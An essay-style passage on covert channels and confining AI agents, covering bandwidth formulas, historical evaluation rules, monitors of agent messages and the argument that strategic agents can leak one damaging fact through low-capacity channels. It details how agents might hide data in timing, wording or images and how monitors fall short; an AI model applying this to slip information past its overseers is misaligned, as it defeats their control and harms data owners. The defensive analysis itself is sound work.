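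This reply works well for the accountant's boundary statement. Nobody has to analyse a column for anything that the virtual machine does not share with the desktop, such as a clipboard or a folder. Noninterference also explains why keeping the workbook outside the virtual machine helps so much. If two workbooks have the same twelve figures but differ in every other cell, and only those figures enter the virtual machine, the agent starts from the same information in both cases. Nothing it does can then depend on the other cells. This holds for any model, however dishonest, provided that the program preparing the sheet adds nothing else from the workbook, the agent has no memory of the workbook from an earlier session, and it can't learn about the workbook through shared hardware.

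The reply is much weaker if the agent has to read the whole workbook and write the supplier a covering note. The note is an authorised channel, so in step 4 the analyst would label it L and disregard it. That made sense when the question was whether two programs could communicate at all. Here the firm wants the agent to communicate some things and not others, and the agent's choice of words could depend on any cell it has read. Analysing the boundary shows that the note crosses it, but not what the wording reveals. A chart or screenshot attached to the note raises the same problem.

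Graphical interfaces also make the boundary harder to describe. None of the 28 operations in Zhao and colleagues is a click, and the researchers aim partly to spare agents from operating graphical interfaces. For a computer-use agent, a row labelled "click" would need an entry in nearly every column. The analyst could instead write a row for each function of each application, but without the source code they would have to rely on manuals, which can leave out a lot, as the Xenix comparison shows.

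Drawing the boundary around the entire virtual machine avoids most of this work, because the analyst then has to examine only the network connection, the link to the model's provider, the virtual devices and the shared hardware. But the first two carry text and images of almost any kind, so most of the difficulty shifts from finding the channels to judging their contents.

### What federal guidance asks for

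The US standards institute, NIST, still includes covert channel analysis in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under the relevant control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, an organisation identifies potential avenues for covert storage channels, timing channels or both, and estimates their maximum bandwidth. Optional additions include testing some of the channels to find out which are exploitable.

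According to the guidance, developers are best placed to identify such channels, and the analysis is meaningful where information might flow between security domains without authorisation. One example is a system that holds export-controlled information and connects to outside networks. An agent that has a confidential workbook and a supplier's website open at the same time poses a similar risk, even if the workbook is less sensitive.

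However, CSF Tools doesn't list SC-31 in any of the default baselines, the starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems and for privacy. An organisation that follows only a baseline therefore doesn't have to look for covert channels. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* also leaves the reference monitor and the trusted path out of every baseline. NIST is developing overlays that adapt the catalogue to AI systems, and these could require covert channel analysis for agents.

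## Measuring and reducing what the channels can carry

A list of channels doesn't tell the accountant's firm which ones to deal with first. That depends largely on how much each can carry.

### Millen's method

A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information without error. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of different transmissions that take exactly time *t*. Choosing one of them conveys log<sub>2</sub> *N*(*t*) bits, so the capacity is

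*C* = lim<sub>*t*→∞</sub> (log<sub>2</sub> *N*(*t*)) / *t*

If every bit took 20 milliseconds, a sender could choose among 2<sup>50</sup> sequences in one second, and the capacity would be 50 bits per second. The calculation is harder when a 1 takes longer than a 0, or when the time depends on the previous bit. In 1989, Jonathan Millen used Claude Shannon's information theory to develop a method for calculating the capacity of such channels. Gligor applies it to measurements of Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2 Model 80.

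The example uses the inode table, which one program can fill to signal another, just as with the file table. The time to send each bit depends only on the state the previous bit left the table in, so a graph with two states can represent the channel. Each bit requires two switches between programs, at 3 milliseconds each. Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds and closing one takes 0.2 milliseconds. Adding the times for the steps in each transition gives the graph's four transition times.

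| Table before | Bit | Table after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | Full | 18 ms |
| Full | 0 | Not full | 18.4 ms |
| Not full | 0 | Not full | 18.2 ms |
| Not full | 1 | Full | 30 ms |

Let *F*(*t*) be the number of transmissions of length *t* that start with a full table, and *R*(*t*) the number that start with room in it. Every transmission begins with either a 0 or a 1, and the rest is a shorter transmission from the resulting state:

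*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 18) + *R*(*t* − 18.4)

*R*(*t*) = *R*(*t* − 18.2) + *F*(*t* − 30)

Over long periods, both numbers grow in proportion to *x*<sup>*t*</sup> for some *x*. Substituting this into the two equations and eliminating the constants leaves

(1 − *x*<sup>−18</sup>)(1 − *x*<sup>−18.2</sup>) = *x*<sup>−48.4</sup>

where 48.4 is the time it takes to go from full to not full and back. The largest solution is about 1.03356. The capacity is log<sub>2</sub> *x*, or 0.0476 bits per millisecond, which is about 47.6 bits per second. (Gligor prints *x* as 1.003356, which doesn't satisfy the equation, but the printed capacity of 47.63 is correct.)

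### A simpler formula

Tsai and Gligor had published a quicker estimate in 1988:

*B* = *b* / (*T*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>s</sub> + 2*T*<sub>cs</sub>)

Here *T*<sub>r</sub> is the average time to read a bit and prepare for the next one, *T*<sub>s</sub> is the average time to set a bit, and *T*<sub>cs</sub> is the time to switch between programs. The encoding factor *b* is usually 1. For the inode table, the three terms in the denominator are 12.1, 3.05 and 6 milliseconds. This gives 47.28 bits per second, which is very close to Millen's result.

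The formula in effect divides one bit by the average of the four transition times. It assumes that zeros and ones are equally common, which is reasonable if they take about the same time to send. In such cases on Secure Xenix, its results differed from those of Millen's method by at most 20%. If one bit is quicker to send, a sender can use it more often, and Millen's method allows for this.

The difference is larger for another Secure Xenix channel, which depends on whether a directory is empty. There a 1 takes about three seconds and a 0 less than half a second. The simple formula gives 0.572 bits per second, while solving Millen's equation gives 0.744. (Gligor prints 0.512 for Millen's method. That doesn't follow from the printed value of *x*, and it can't be the maximum if the simpler method already gives more.)

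### What an estimate should assume

Other programs on a busy machine add noise and delay, which can reduce a channel's bandwidth by up to about 75%. Gligor nevertheless says estimates should assume that the sender and receiver have the machine to themselves and need no time to synchronise. The interference depends on the system and its load, so nobody can rely on it. An agent that fills in forms overnight on an otherwise idle machine comes close to the worst case.

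The measurements should also use the fastest calls that would work in a realistic scenario. On Unix, ten to forty calls may alter or view a single variable, and the time a call takes can depend on whether it succeeds. Switching times vary so much that Gligor suggests repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times and taking the minimum. Underestimating a channel's capacity leaves the system exposed, while overestimating it can lead developers to slow the system down unnecessarily.

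Under an optional part of NIST's current control, reproduced in SPARTA's *SC-31(3)*, an organisation measures selected channels in the system's operational environment. These measurements show how the channels behave under the real configuration and workload, but they don't replace the worst-case estimate, because the channels could carry more if the workload became lighter.

A rate isn't very informative for a channel that carries a fixed amount and then disappears. Gligor calls these transient channels and warns that they still matter if the amount is large. The supplier's form is similar, because the agent submits it only once. If the site can observe the order in which the agent fills in the twelve fields, the 12! possible orders could carry up to log<sub>2</sub>(12!), or about 28.8 bits. The firm therefore needs to limit bits per submission as well as bits per second.

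### Channels used together

A sender may be able to use several channels at once. Gligor suggests approximating the maximum combined bandwidth by adding the bandwidths of the channels used in parallel and setting the switching time to zero. Shieh (1999), in *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, confirms that the total can't exceed this sum but shows that it can be much lower.

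The Xenix call that creates a file, for example, checks three shared resources in sequence. If the first check fails, the call stops and reveals nothing about the other two. The caller can therefore distinguish only four outcomes, where three independent yes-or-no channels would have eight. For *N* resources checked in this way, Shieh gives the capacity as

*C* = log<sub>2</sub>(*N* + 1) / (2*T*<sub>cs</sub> + *T*<sub>a</sub> + *T*<sub>v</sub> + *T*<sub>env</sub>)

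where the last three terms are the times to alter the variables, view them and set up the environment. With three resources, each call carries two bits, twice as much as a single channel but less than the sum of three. The formula assumes that every transition takes the same time. It also doesn't apply to counters that can take many values, which need a separate calculation because a small graph can't represent them.

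The evaluation criteria did not require developers to consider combinations of channels, although Gligor recommended it. The omission could be serious for an agent, because every message has a time, a size and a wording that can each carry information. Ten channels that each carry 0.9 bits per second would all pass a limit of 1 bit per second, but together they could carry up to 9.

### How fast is too fast

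*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the evaluation criteria, classes any bandwidth over 100 bits per second as high. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device could print it. The guideline accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, because some slow channels are deeply embedded in a system's design and reducing their bandwidth would cost too much. Wherever possible, the system should be able to audit the use of channels that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

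The Multics developers set out more detailed duties. The table also shows how long it would take to leak a 256-bit encryption key, a common size today.

| Bandwidth, bits per second | What Loepere required on Multics | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | Remove the channel or slow it down | Under 2.6 seconds |
| 10 to 100 | Remove it, slow it down, or detect and audit attempts to use it | 2.6 to 26 seconds |
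| 1 to 10 | Any of these, or document it in the security administrator's manual | 26 seconds to 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| Under 1 | Nothing | Over 4 minutes 16 seconds |

The inode-table channel falls in the group of 10 to 100 bits per second and could carry the key in 5.4 seconds. The two sets of rules differ on channels between 0.1 and 1 bit per second. Multics could ignore them, but the criteria called for the system to be able to audit them. At 0.1 bits per second, the key would take 42 minutes and 40 seconds to send.

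Gligor acknowledges that the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second are "not justified based on any specific policy". They reflect a judgment that stricter limits would slow systems down and that 1 bit per second is tolerable in most settings. The tolerable rate depends on what could leak, so Gligor recommends choosing limits for each application. For a 64-bit key that stays in use for an eight-hour session, Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. At that rate, the 256-bit key would take more than 35 hours to leak.

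US guidance no longer gives a number for the maximum bandwidth of covert channels. The control text in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth* lets each organisation set its own maximum, and says that covert channels, especially timing channels, usually can't be completely eliminated without a significant loss of performance.

### Partitioning resources and removing features

The most complete remedy is to stop sharing the resource. On Multics, administrators could give each program its own disk quota and keep the total within the disk's capacity. A program that used up its quota then had no visible effect on any other program's.

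The loss of performance depends on the resource. Gligor reports that developers could partition the names of Unix message queues and similar objects by security level with little loss. Partitioning memory is less efficient, because one program can't use what another leaves idle. Programs can't divide a memory bus this way, but they can take turns using it. A scheduler could arrange this by running programs simultaneously only when they have the same security level. If every waiting program has a different level, all the processors but one stay idle, so Gligor suggests letting administrators turn this mode on only when they need it.

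Developers can close other channels by removing a feature. The bill in Lampson's example stops being a channel if the system sets fixed limits on use and doesn't bill users individually, or if it produces a separate bill for each security level. Gligor thought neither change would cause much trouble. But developers may be unable to change Unix's refusal to delete a directory that contains files, because existing programs depend on it. If a feature has to stay but nothing critical relies on its answers, Loepere suggests making them less precise. For instance, if a program asks for the colour of a leaf, the system could answer "orange" without specifying the shade.

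The accountant's firm can give the agent's virtual machine a fixed amount of memory and disk space. This closes the channels that depend on using up either one, but leaves some capacity unused. The virtual machine still shares the memory bus with whatever else runs on the host.

### Randomness, delays and decoys

Unix traditionally numbered its running programs in sequence. A program could start two others and compare their numbers to detect whether a different program had started one in between. Gligor puts the bandwidth of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random can make the bandwidth negligible, with almost no effect on performance. If there are too few numbers to randomise well, the system may also have to delay the calls that report them.

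Delays work best for channels in which a program uses up a resource, because the system can delay only the refusals. Refusals are rare in normal use, so the delay hardly affects honest programs. Delaying a channel that depends on counting ordinary events would slow everyone down. Loepere adds that the delay must cover every case in which the channel could work and must not hold up the rest of the system.

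The choice of formula matters here because the delay makes one bit much slower to send than the other. Suppose a developer wants to reduce the inode-table channel to 1 bit per second by delaying every refused request. According to the simple formula, a delay of about two seconds is enough. But Millen's equation shows that the channel would still carry about 2.5 bits per second, because a sender could mostly send the bit that doesn't involve a refusal. The delay would have to be about 6.3 seconds to reach 1 bit per second.

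Developers must also choose where in the code to put the delay. Putting it near the point where a program makes its request lets them set it separately for each call, but they have to write more code and may miss a route to the resource. A single delay deeper in the system covers every call that uses the resource, but it has to be long enough for the fastest channel, so it slows some calls more than necessary. Gligor recommends making delays adjustable, since the same software may later run on faster hardware.

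Developers can also run decoy programs that change the shared variables at random and take turns on the processor. Tsai and Gligor found that these decoys could reduce the bandwidth of typical channels by up to about 75%. A 75% reduction would leave the inode table channel with about 12 bits per second, still in the same Multics group as before. The decoys also take processor time from legitimate programs, so they seem a poor choice where partitioning or delays are available.

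### Fuzzy time

Some channels don't require a program to request anything. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes one in which a program on one processor either floods the shared memory bus or leaves it idle, and a program on another processor detects the change in speed. This channel can carry more than 1,000 bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second.

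The receiving program needs a clock to notice the change. Hu therefore developed fuzzy time, a set of techniques that add noise to every clock a program can use. Fuzzy time was part of the VAX security kernel, a virtual machine manager that Digital Equipment designed for class A1. Anything that arrives on a regular schedule, such as data from a disk, can serve as a clock, so hiding the time of day wasn't enough. The kernel held all such events and delivered them together at random moments, on average 20 milliseconds apart. The receiver could then take only about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. Each processor also had its own fuzzy clock, so the sender couldn't tell when the receiver was taking a reading.

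Hu reported that less than 10 bits per second remained. Gray learned from the developers that this figure came from building a sender and receiver and timing them. Such a test sets only a lower limit on the capacity, since a better-designed pair might be faster. Hu and Gray considered an exact calculation intractable. Even for a tenth of a second, it would require finding the best probability distribution over 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs.

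Trostle (1993) then modelled a fuzzy-time system with the VAX kernel's average interval of 20 milliseconds and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second. Trostle also suggested countermeasures, including a redesigned scheduler. The two figures may not describe the same channel, but the higher one supports Gray's warning about relying on a single test.

In benchmarks, fuzzy time used only 5–6% of the processor's time. Gray points out that this measures how much work gets done and leaves out the delay to each request. A disk request waits for one tick before it starts, and the reply waits for another, which could noticeably slow a database. Programs also lose access to an accurate clock, which may rule out fuzzy time for real-time systems. The kernel needs a large supply of random numbers, and the VAX developers accepted lower-quality ones to get enough, but much of the protection is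 lost if an attacker can predict the ticks.

Gray proposed a different scheme, probabilistic partitioning, that would let programs keep accurate clocks. At each tick of a central clock, the bus would switch at random between a secure mode and a normal one. How often the bus is in secure mode sets a precise tradeoff between performance and the channel's capacity, and using secure mode all the time closes the channel. The scheme needs suitable bus controllers, so a firm couldn't simply install it on an existing computer.

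In *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen (Short Paper)*, Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011) revisited fuzzy time for virtual machines in the cloud, investigating whether it could work in Xen, a modern virtual machine manager, on processors that let programs read a counter of processor cycles. Fuzzy time would help protect the accountant against another program on the same host, but hardly at all against the supplier. The agent's clicks are often seconds apart, so shifting them by about 20 milliseconds leaves their pattern almost intact.

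### Auditing

Auditing leaves a channel open but records its use, which is meant to deter users. The log has to identify the sender, the receiver and the variable they used, and users must not be able to bypass it. The criteria required only that a system be able to audit storage channels, not that anyone turn the auditing on.

Loepere compares disk-space requests, which suit auditing, with page faults, which don't. A program that finds a disk full rarely requests more space right away, so a long run of refused requests looks suspicious. Page faults, in which the system has to fetch memory from disk, happen constantly. Recording all of them could make the system uselessly slow, and an auditor reading the log still couldn't tell a signal from ordinary work.

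Gligor describes further problems with auditing. The same system call can both alter and view a variable, and several channels can share a call, so an auditor may not be able to tell from the log which program was sending, or whether any was. Senders can disguise their use of a channel as noise. If they encrypt the data first, the auditor can't find out what leaked. Auditing is impractical for channels that depend on contention for shared hardware.

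A log can easily record everything an agent clicks and types, and a reviewer could easily find a pasted column in it. The pauses between actions, like page faults, vary in normal use. They depend on the length of the model's reasoning and the load on the provider's servers, so an unusual pause is weak evidence of a leak.

### A monitor for outgoing messages

A monitor that Metere described in May 2026 applies several of these ideas to the messages an agent sends. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the monitor. Each outgoing text goes through up to ten stages, which can allow, rewrite, delay or cancel it. Some stages remove invisible characters and put data fields in a standard order. Others replace synonyms, contractions and passive sentences with standard forms, so that choosing one wording over another no longer carries information.

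The monitor also keeps a capacity budget for each destination. A scanner estimates how many hidden bits a message could carry and deducts them from the budget, which refills at a set rate. A block of *n* characters in base64, a common way of writing data as text, counts as up to 6*n* bits. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. The estimates are deliberately high, so a legitimate attachment can also use up the budget. Someone who can observe several destinations could receive more hidden data than any one budget allows, because the budgets add up.

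To measure what remains, Metere ran programs that hide random bits in messages and other programs that try to recover them. If *X* is the hidden bit and *Y* the recovered one, the remaining capacity is their mutual information:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log<sub>2</sub> [ *p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

The result is 1 if the receiver always recovers a random hidden bit and 0 if its output is unrelated to that bit. Metere estimates mutual information directly, subtracts a standard correction for small samples, and treats negative results as zero. A common shortcut calculates capacity from the receiver's accuracy alone. If a receiver that is only guessing happens to get 52% right in a limited test, the shortcut gives a capacity of about 0.001 bits.

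The text tests used 20 trials for each channel and setting. By default, the monitor enforces only the stages that don't change a message's visible meaning and a block on recognisable login details. The other stages only log what they would have done.

| Tests | Capacity removed by default | Capacity removed with every stage enforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of invisible character, look-alike letters, and the order of data fields | 100% | 100% |
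| Number of spaces, repeated punctuation, choice of synonyms, and base64 blocks | 0% | 100% |
| Timing of messages | Not tested | 100% |

Metere reports an average of 60.2% by default and 100% with full enforcement. The average covers eleven channels, though the published results list only ten. The default settings flagged every trial on the four channels they left open. Rounding message send times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Releasing messages at a fixed pace closed it but makes users wait.

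The monitor also cuts the number of shades in each colour channel of an image from 256 to 64. This changes a pixel's value by at most two and reduces recovery of data hidden in the two lowest bits to chance. The monitor doesn't remove data from higher bits, because that would distort the picture more. It can't eliminate a picture's overall brightness, so it rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, which can still carry up to three bits per image. Pictures signed by an approved program, such as a screenshot tool, pass unchanged. If an attacker takes over that program, the program can keep signing pictures until it restarts.

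Gray's objection to Hu's measurement applies here too. Metere's tests show that the monitor defeated the encoders they used, but not that it would defeat every other encoder. The stage that standardises wording covers only the wording choices on its list, while an agent writing to the supplier could also vary which facts it mentions or how it arranges them. Another stage has a language model rewrite the whole message, which should remove more of this variation, but Metere left it out of the measurements because its output varies and it needs a live model. The rewriting model might also follow instructions hidden in the text.

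The monitor would need changes before it could confine a computer-use agent. It intercepts text when an agent's software sends a message, but the accountant's agent types into a browser, so a similar check would have to go in the program that carries out the agent's actions. Rewriting would also be inappropriate for the form, which needs exact figures. The program can instead compare each value with the approved one and write it in a single standard format.

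### Proposals from AgenticOS

The AgenticOS design by Zhao and colleagues, from June 2026, includes four measures against covert channels. The system would collect outgoing requests and send them in fixed time windows. It would pad structured outputs to fixed block sizes. For highly sensitive work, it would restrict outputs to templates or to fields with a fixed list of values. Rate limits on requests would reduce whatever remained. At a lower level, the kernel would allocate processor time on a predictable schedule, giving programs less opportunity to signal by affecting one another's speed.

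Zhao and colleagues give no bandwidth for any of these, before or after, because the design is still conceptual. They expect to reduce covert channels to low rates that people can model and monitor. The table shows what evidence exists for each agent defence.

| Defence | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removing invisible characters and standardising field order | Metere | Measured with working encoders |
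| Standardising synonyms, contractions and sentence forms | Metere | Measured for the forms on its list |
| Releasing messages at a fixed pace | Metere | Measured |
| Capacity budget for each destination | Metere | Built, but with no separate measurement |
| Rewriting by a language model | Metere | Built, but not measured |
| Fixed time windows, padding, templates and rate limits | Zhao and colleagues | Proposed only |

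Suppose the AgenticOS measures limit an agent to one message per window, and every message has the same size and content. The agent can then choose only whether to send the message, which conveys at most one bit per window. With ten-second windows, the channel would stay within the old limit of 0.1 bits per second. A field with eight permitted values would add at most three bits each time the agent used it. A free-text field would add far more, and neither windows nor padding would reduce that.

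The accountant's firm can use the same approach to limit what the agent can signal through the order and speed of its typing, which the firm's boundary statement left open. The agent hands the twelve values to the checking program, which enters them in a fixed order and at a fixed pace, starting at a scheduled time. The supplier then learns nothing from the order or the pauses, although the agent can still signal one bit by withholding the values. This works on a form that looks the same every month, but on an unfamiliar site the agent has to explore before it can fill anything in. The program can space the page requests evenly, but the agent still chooses which pages to open and how many.

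## How small a leak is small enough

The accountant's agent can still give the supplier one bit a month by choosing whether to withhold the twelve values. Under the old evaluation criteria, most channels slower than 1 bit per second were acceptable, and this one is far slower. But the firm cares about damage, which a limit on bits doesn't always limit.

There is a good case for tolerating slow channels, because stealing data in bulk through them takes too long to be attractive. At 1 bit per second, a one-megabyte workbook takes about three months. Closing them can also ruin a system for its honest users. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a database in which an update goes through only if every user agrees, so one user can signal to another by refusing. Making votes fail at random obscures the signal. In the paper's model with fifteen users, a failure rate of 10% per vote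 cuts the channel from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15 bits, but an honest update takes nearly five attempts on average. At 20%, the channel still carries about 0.03 bits per attempt, and an honest update takes an average of 28 attempts. The paper concludes that practical high-assurance systems will always have some covert channels.

### The case for tolerating none

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, had taken the opposite view, that most systems holding data some of their users may not see should have no covert channels at all, because slowing a channel only makes the attacker wait. A channel so noisy that it carries a millionth of a usable bit per second still leaks the secret answer to a yes-or-no question in about twelve days. If a channel delivers one bit every thousand seconds and a quarter of the bits are wrong, repeating the answer gives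 the receiver 99% confidence after around five hours.

Proctor and Neumann allowed some exceptions. A slow channel does no harm if every user has clearance for everything, or if the data stop being secret before they can leak. It may also be tolerable if all the data can be priced, because an attack is then worthwhile only if the data are worth more than the attack costs. Proctor and Neumann thought it foolish to price national secrets, but a supplier's discount can be priced, so this exception may well apply to the accountant's firm.

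Proctor and Neumann proposed avoiding the channels that come from shared resources by giving each security level its own processors and sharing only simpler devices, such as disk drives and network links, whose allocation untrusted programs could not influence. A special disk drive would let high-level machines read low-level data without the low-level machines detecting it. Nobody had built such a drive, and Proctor and Neumann weren't certain anyone could. One processor per level would also be impractical with hundreds of levels, so they suggested grouping levels in those cases so that anyone allowed to use a processor may see everything on it.

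The firm could follow this approach by running the agent on a separate physical computer, where no other program shares its processor or memory bus, but this wouldn't help with the form. Proctor and Neumann wrote that releasing secret data to a lower level always exploits a covert channel, since other data can travel with whatever the user means to release. They wanted a person to perform some critical step by hand. The accountant's whole task is a release of this kind, so even with their architecture, the firm would still rely on someone to check the twelve values.

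### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang accepted that some channels would remain, but they objected to judging them by capacity alone. Capacity is a long-run average, so it can be very misleading about a short message. They imagined a noiseless channel on which the first bit takes 1 tick of a clock, the next takes 2, the next 4, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 ticks, so the capacity is

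*C* = lim<sub>*n*→∞</sub> *n* / (2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) = 0

This channel has a capacity of zero, yet it delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. A channel that carried 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards would also have a capacity of zero.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies how long a message the system may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. An organisation could tighten the criterion when its data became more sensitive. They did not recommend particular values.

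A later *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* separates systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information gets out from those that fail only if information flows fast enough. The accountant's workbook is vulnerable in both ways, because an attacker needs a sustained flow to steal the whole price list but only one bit to learn that the firm has no other supplier.

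### A sender that chooses what to leak

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that a limit on leakage may not limit harm at all if the sender can reason about what to send. The note, published in June, starts from Lampson's customer, service and owner. The argument has four premises:

1. Some capacity remains. The customer can't write the bill and can check only that it looks plausible, so the only guarantee left is Lampson's fallback, a bound on the channel's capacity.
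2. The service and its owner can both reason, and they share knowledge about the world. This gives them Schelling points, which are choices that people settle on without discussion because they stand out, such as meeting under the station clock.
3. The data contain or imply some fact that is small but very damaging, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan. Both parties know that this fact matters.
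4. They can therefore settle on which fact to send without using the channel to agree on it. The channel has to carry only the answer, which may take a single bit.

Schroeder de Witt concludes that the classical bound still holds but no longer implies the harm is small. He argues that AI agents fit these premises because nobody can fully specify their behaviour, outsiders generally can't predict the conventions they learn, and capable agents can communicate in ways that are hard to detect.

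An argument from low capacity to low harm still works, he says, if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic, so it doesn't pick out the most damaging fact.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact available to them. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to convey the fact, and it is at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer.

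A channel can satisfy the last condition and still reveal a lot. If a fact is equally likely to be true or false, its entropy is one bit, so a channel that carries half a bit satisfies the condition. But that can be enough for the receiver to guess correctly 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt asks for a channel that carries "almost no information" about the fact, which is the safer standard.

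### Ten bits from a 10,000-bit record

Suppose a record contains 10,000 bits, one of which answers a sensitive yes-or-no question, and the firm limits the total leak to 10 bits. The table compares a sender that leaks 10 randomly selected bits with one that chooses which 10 to leak.

| Where the harm lies | Ten bits at random | Ten chosen bits |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the record | 0.1% of the harm | 0.1% of the harm |
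| Entirely in the yes-or-no fact | A 0.1% chance of all the harm | All the harm |

The amount of leakage is the same in every case. Letting the sender choose what to leak makes no difference if the harm is spread evenly, but it makes the expected harm a thousand times greater if the harm lies in one fact. A stricter rate limit wouldn't help much in that case, because at 0.1 bits per second the fact takes only ten seconds to send, even though the whole record takes almost 28 hours.

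One objection is that this is only compression, with shared knowledge as the codebook. Schroeder de Witt partly agrees, since the classical theory already allows for any code. But he replies that the sender compresses according to the damage the data could do, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

### What the argument depends on

The argument assumes a receiver who knows what the signal means. If the supplier's website records the twelve figures and nobody there expects a message, nobody will learn anything from a late form. The risk is greater if the supplier also uses an AI agent, particularly one that deals with the firm's agent every month. Schroeder de Witt cites preliminary work suggesting that coordination depends on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), several pairs of agents with no agreed code developed shared conventions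 through repeated interaction. This is another reason to delete the agent's notes after each job, although two copies of the same model may have much in common from the start.

The harm also has to depend on very few bits. This is true of a diagnosis or a bankruptcy but not of a long price list, where each price is worth only a little. An encryption key is also fairly safe from a small leak. If ten bits of a random 256-bit key leak, an attacker still has 2<sup>246</sup> possibilities to try.

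Schroeder de Witt seems to overstate the contrast between AI agents and ordinary programs in writing that a specified program has "no reason to prefer an aggregated credit score" over any other fragment of the record. Whoever writes a Trojan horse can choose the most damaging fact in advance and program it to send that. Proctor and Neumann were already worried about a program leaking the answer to one crucial question. The new risk is that an agent could choose the fact after reading the data, without anyone having planned the theft.

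The argument applies less to an agent that is misled or mistaken. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page can specify the fact they want, so the harm may still be concentrated in a few bits. However, the misled agent may simply type the answer into an ordinary message, where a content check might catch it. A mistaken agent is not choosing what to leak and has no partner to receive it, so limits on covert channels do not prevent its errors.

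### Measuring leaks by the harm they do

Quantitative information flow, the branch of security theory that measures what an observer learns from a system's output, has ways of counting harm as well as bits. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this work and says the note's contribution concerns confinement, not the discovery that leakage and harm can diverge. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced a function *g*(*w*, *x*), which gives the attacker's gain from making guess *w* when the secret is *x*. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of each secret, the most an attacker can expect to gain before observing anything is

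*V* = max<sub>*w*</sub> Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) *g*(*w*, *x*)

The system's output may let the attacker make a better guess. The leakage is the resulting increase in *V*, averaged over the possible outputs. The function can reward guessing the whole secret, part of it, or a single property such as the yes-or-no fact.

The size of a leak depends on whether the increase in the attacker's chance of guessing is measured as a ratio or a difference. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) shows this with another 10,000-bit secret. A system stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and a program reveals one of them. The attacker's chance of guessing the entire list rises from 2<sup>−10000</sup> to 2<sup>−9990</sup>. The chance of guessing some user's password rises from 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about one in a thousand,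 to certainty. Both chances increase 1,024-fold, so the leak is 10 bits in either case when measured by ratio. Measured by difference, it is negligible for the entire list but nearly as large as possible for some user's password.

Their paper also cites a result that it calls the Miracle Theorem, which explains what a limit on bits can guarantee. It uses min-capacity, a measure based on the chance of guessing a secret in one try. If a channel has a min-capacity of *c* bits, then whatever the attacker knows or wants,

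*V*<sub>after</sub> ≤ 2<sup>*c*</sup> *V*<sub>before</sub>

A small *c* therefore protects a secret that was already very hard to guess, such as the key. It does little to protect a fact that the attacker could already guess half the time, because a single doubling makes the guess certain. Min-capacity is never lower than ordinary capacity and can be higher, so the firm can't put a measured ordinary capacity into this formula. It can count the channel's possible outputs instead. A channel with eight possible outputs has a min-capacity of at most three bits.

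*When Not All Bits Are Equal* (Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider, 2014) assigns a worth to each part of a secret, perhaps in proportion to the harm that disclosure would cause. A ten-digit PIN gets a higher worth than a phone number of the same length. The worth of one part can also reflect what it reveals about another. Smoking habits, for example, are worth more to an attacker because they help predict lung cancer. For the accountant, a harmless-looking delivery date may deserve protection if it shows that the firm is running out of stock.

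Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2016), in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, judge a leak by what it enables an attacker to do. They compare a woman who publishes her grandmother's maiden name on her blog, which is probably harmless, with one who publishes her mother's, which her bank uses to identify callers. Both leaks violate noninterference, but only the second lets an attacker into the account. Under their definition, a system is secure if it gives the attacker no more power to cause harm than the same system would without the leaks. However, they count only attacks that are certain to succeed, so a system with a leak that made a fraud 99% likely to work would still count as secure.

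All these methods require someone to decide what an attacker might want. Schroeder de Witt objects that the agents may choose a fact the overseer never considered. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* partly avoids this by taking the worst case over every function of the secret that an attacker might try to guess. But it measures the increase as a ratio, so, as in the password example, it has trouble distinguishing a negligible gain from a disastrous one.

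### Fixing the format

Schroeder de Witt doubts that better monitoring will solve the problem. He argues that a more capable monitor can read messages more closely and reduce capacity further, but a more capable agent can make better use of whatever remains. He suggests influencing agents' incentives and what they know in common, though he concedes that it is unclear what tools could do the second.

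Some tasks allow a simpler remedy. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026), which cites the strategic confinement note, tests an agent that reads incident reports and tells a receiver which of 16 routes each report should take. The reports also contain a private yes-or-no fact that the receiver doesn't need. A trusted program reads the route from each message and passes on only a standard code for that route, or a rejection. The receiver makes the same decisions as it would with the original messages, including the wrong ones.

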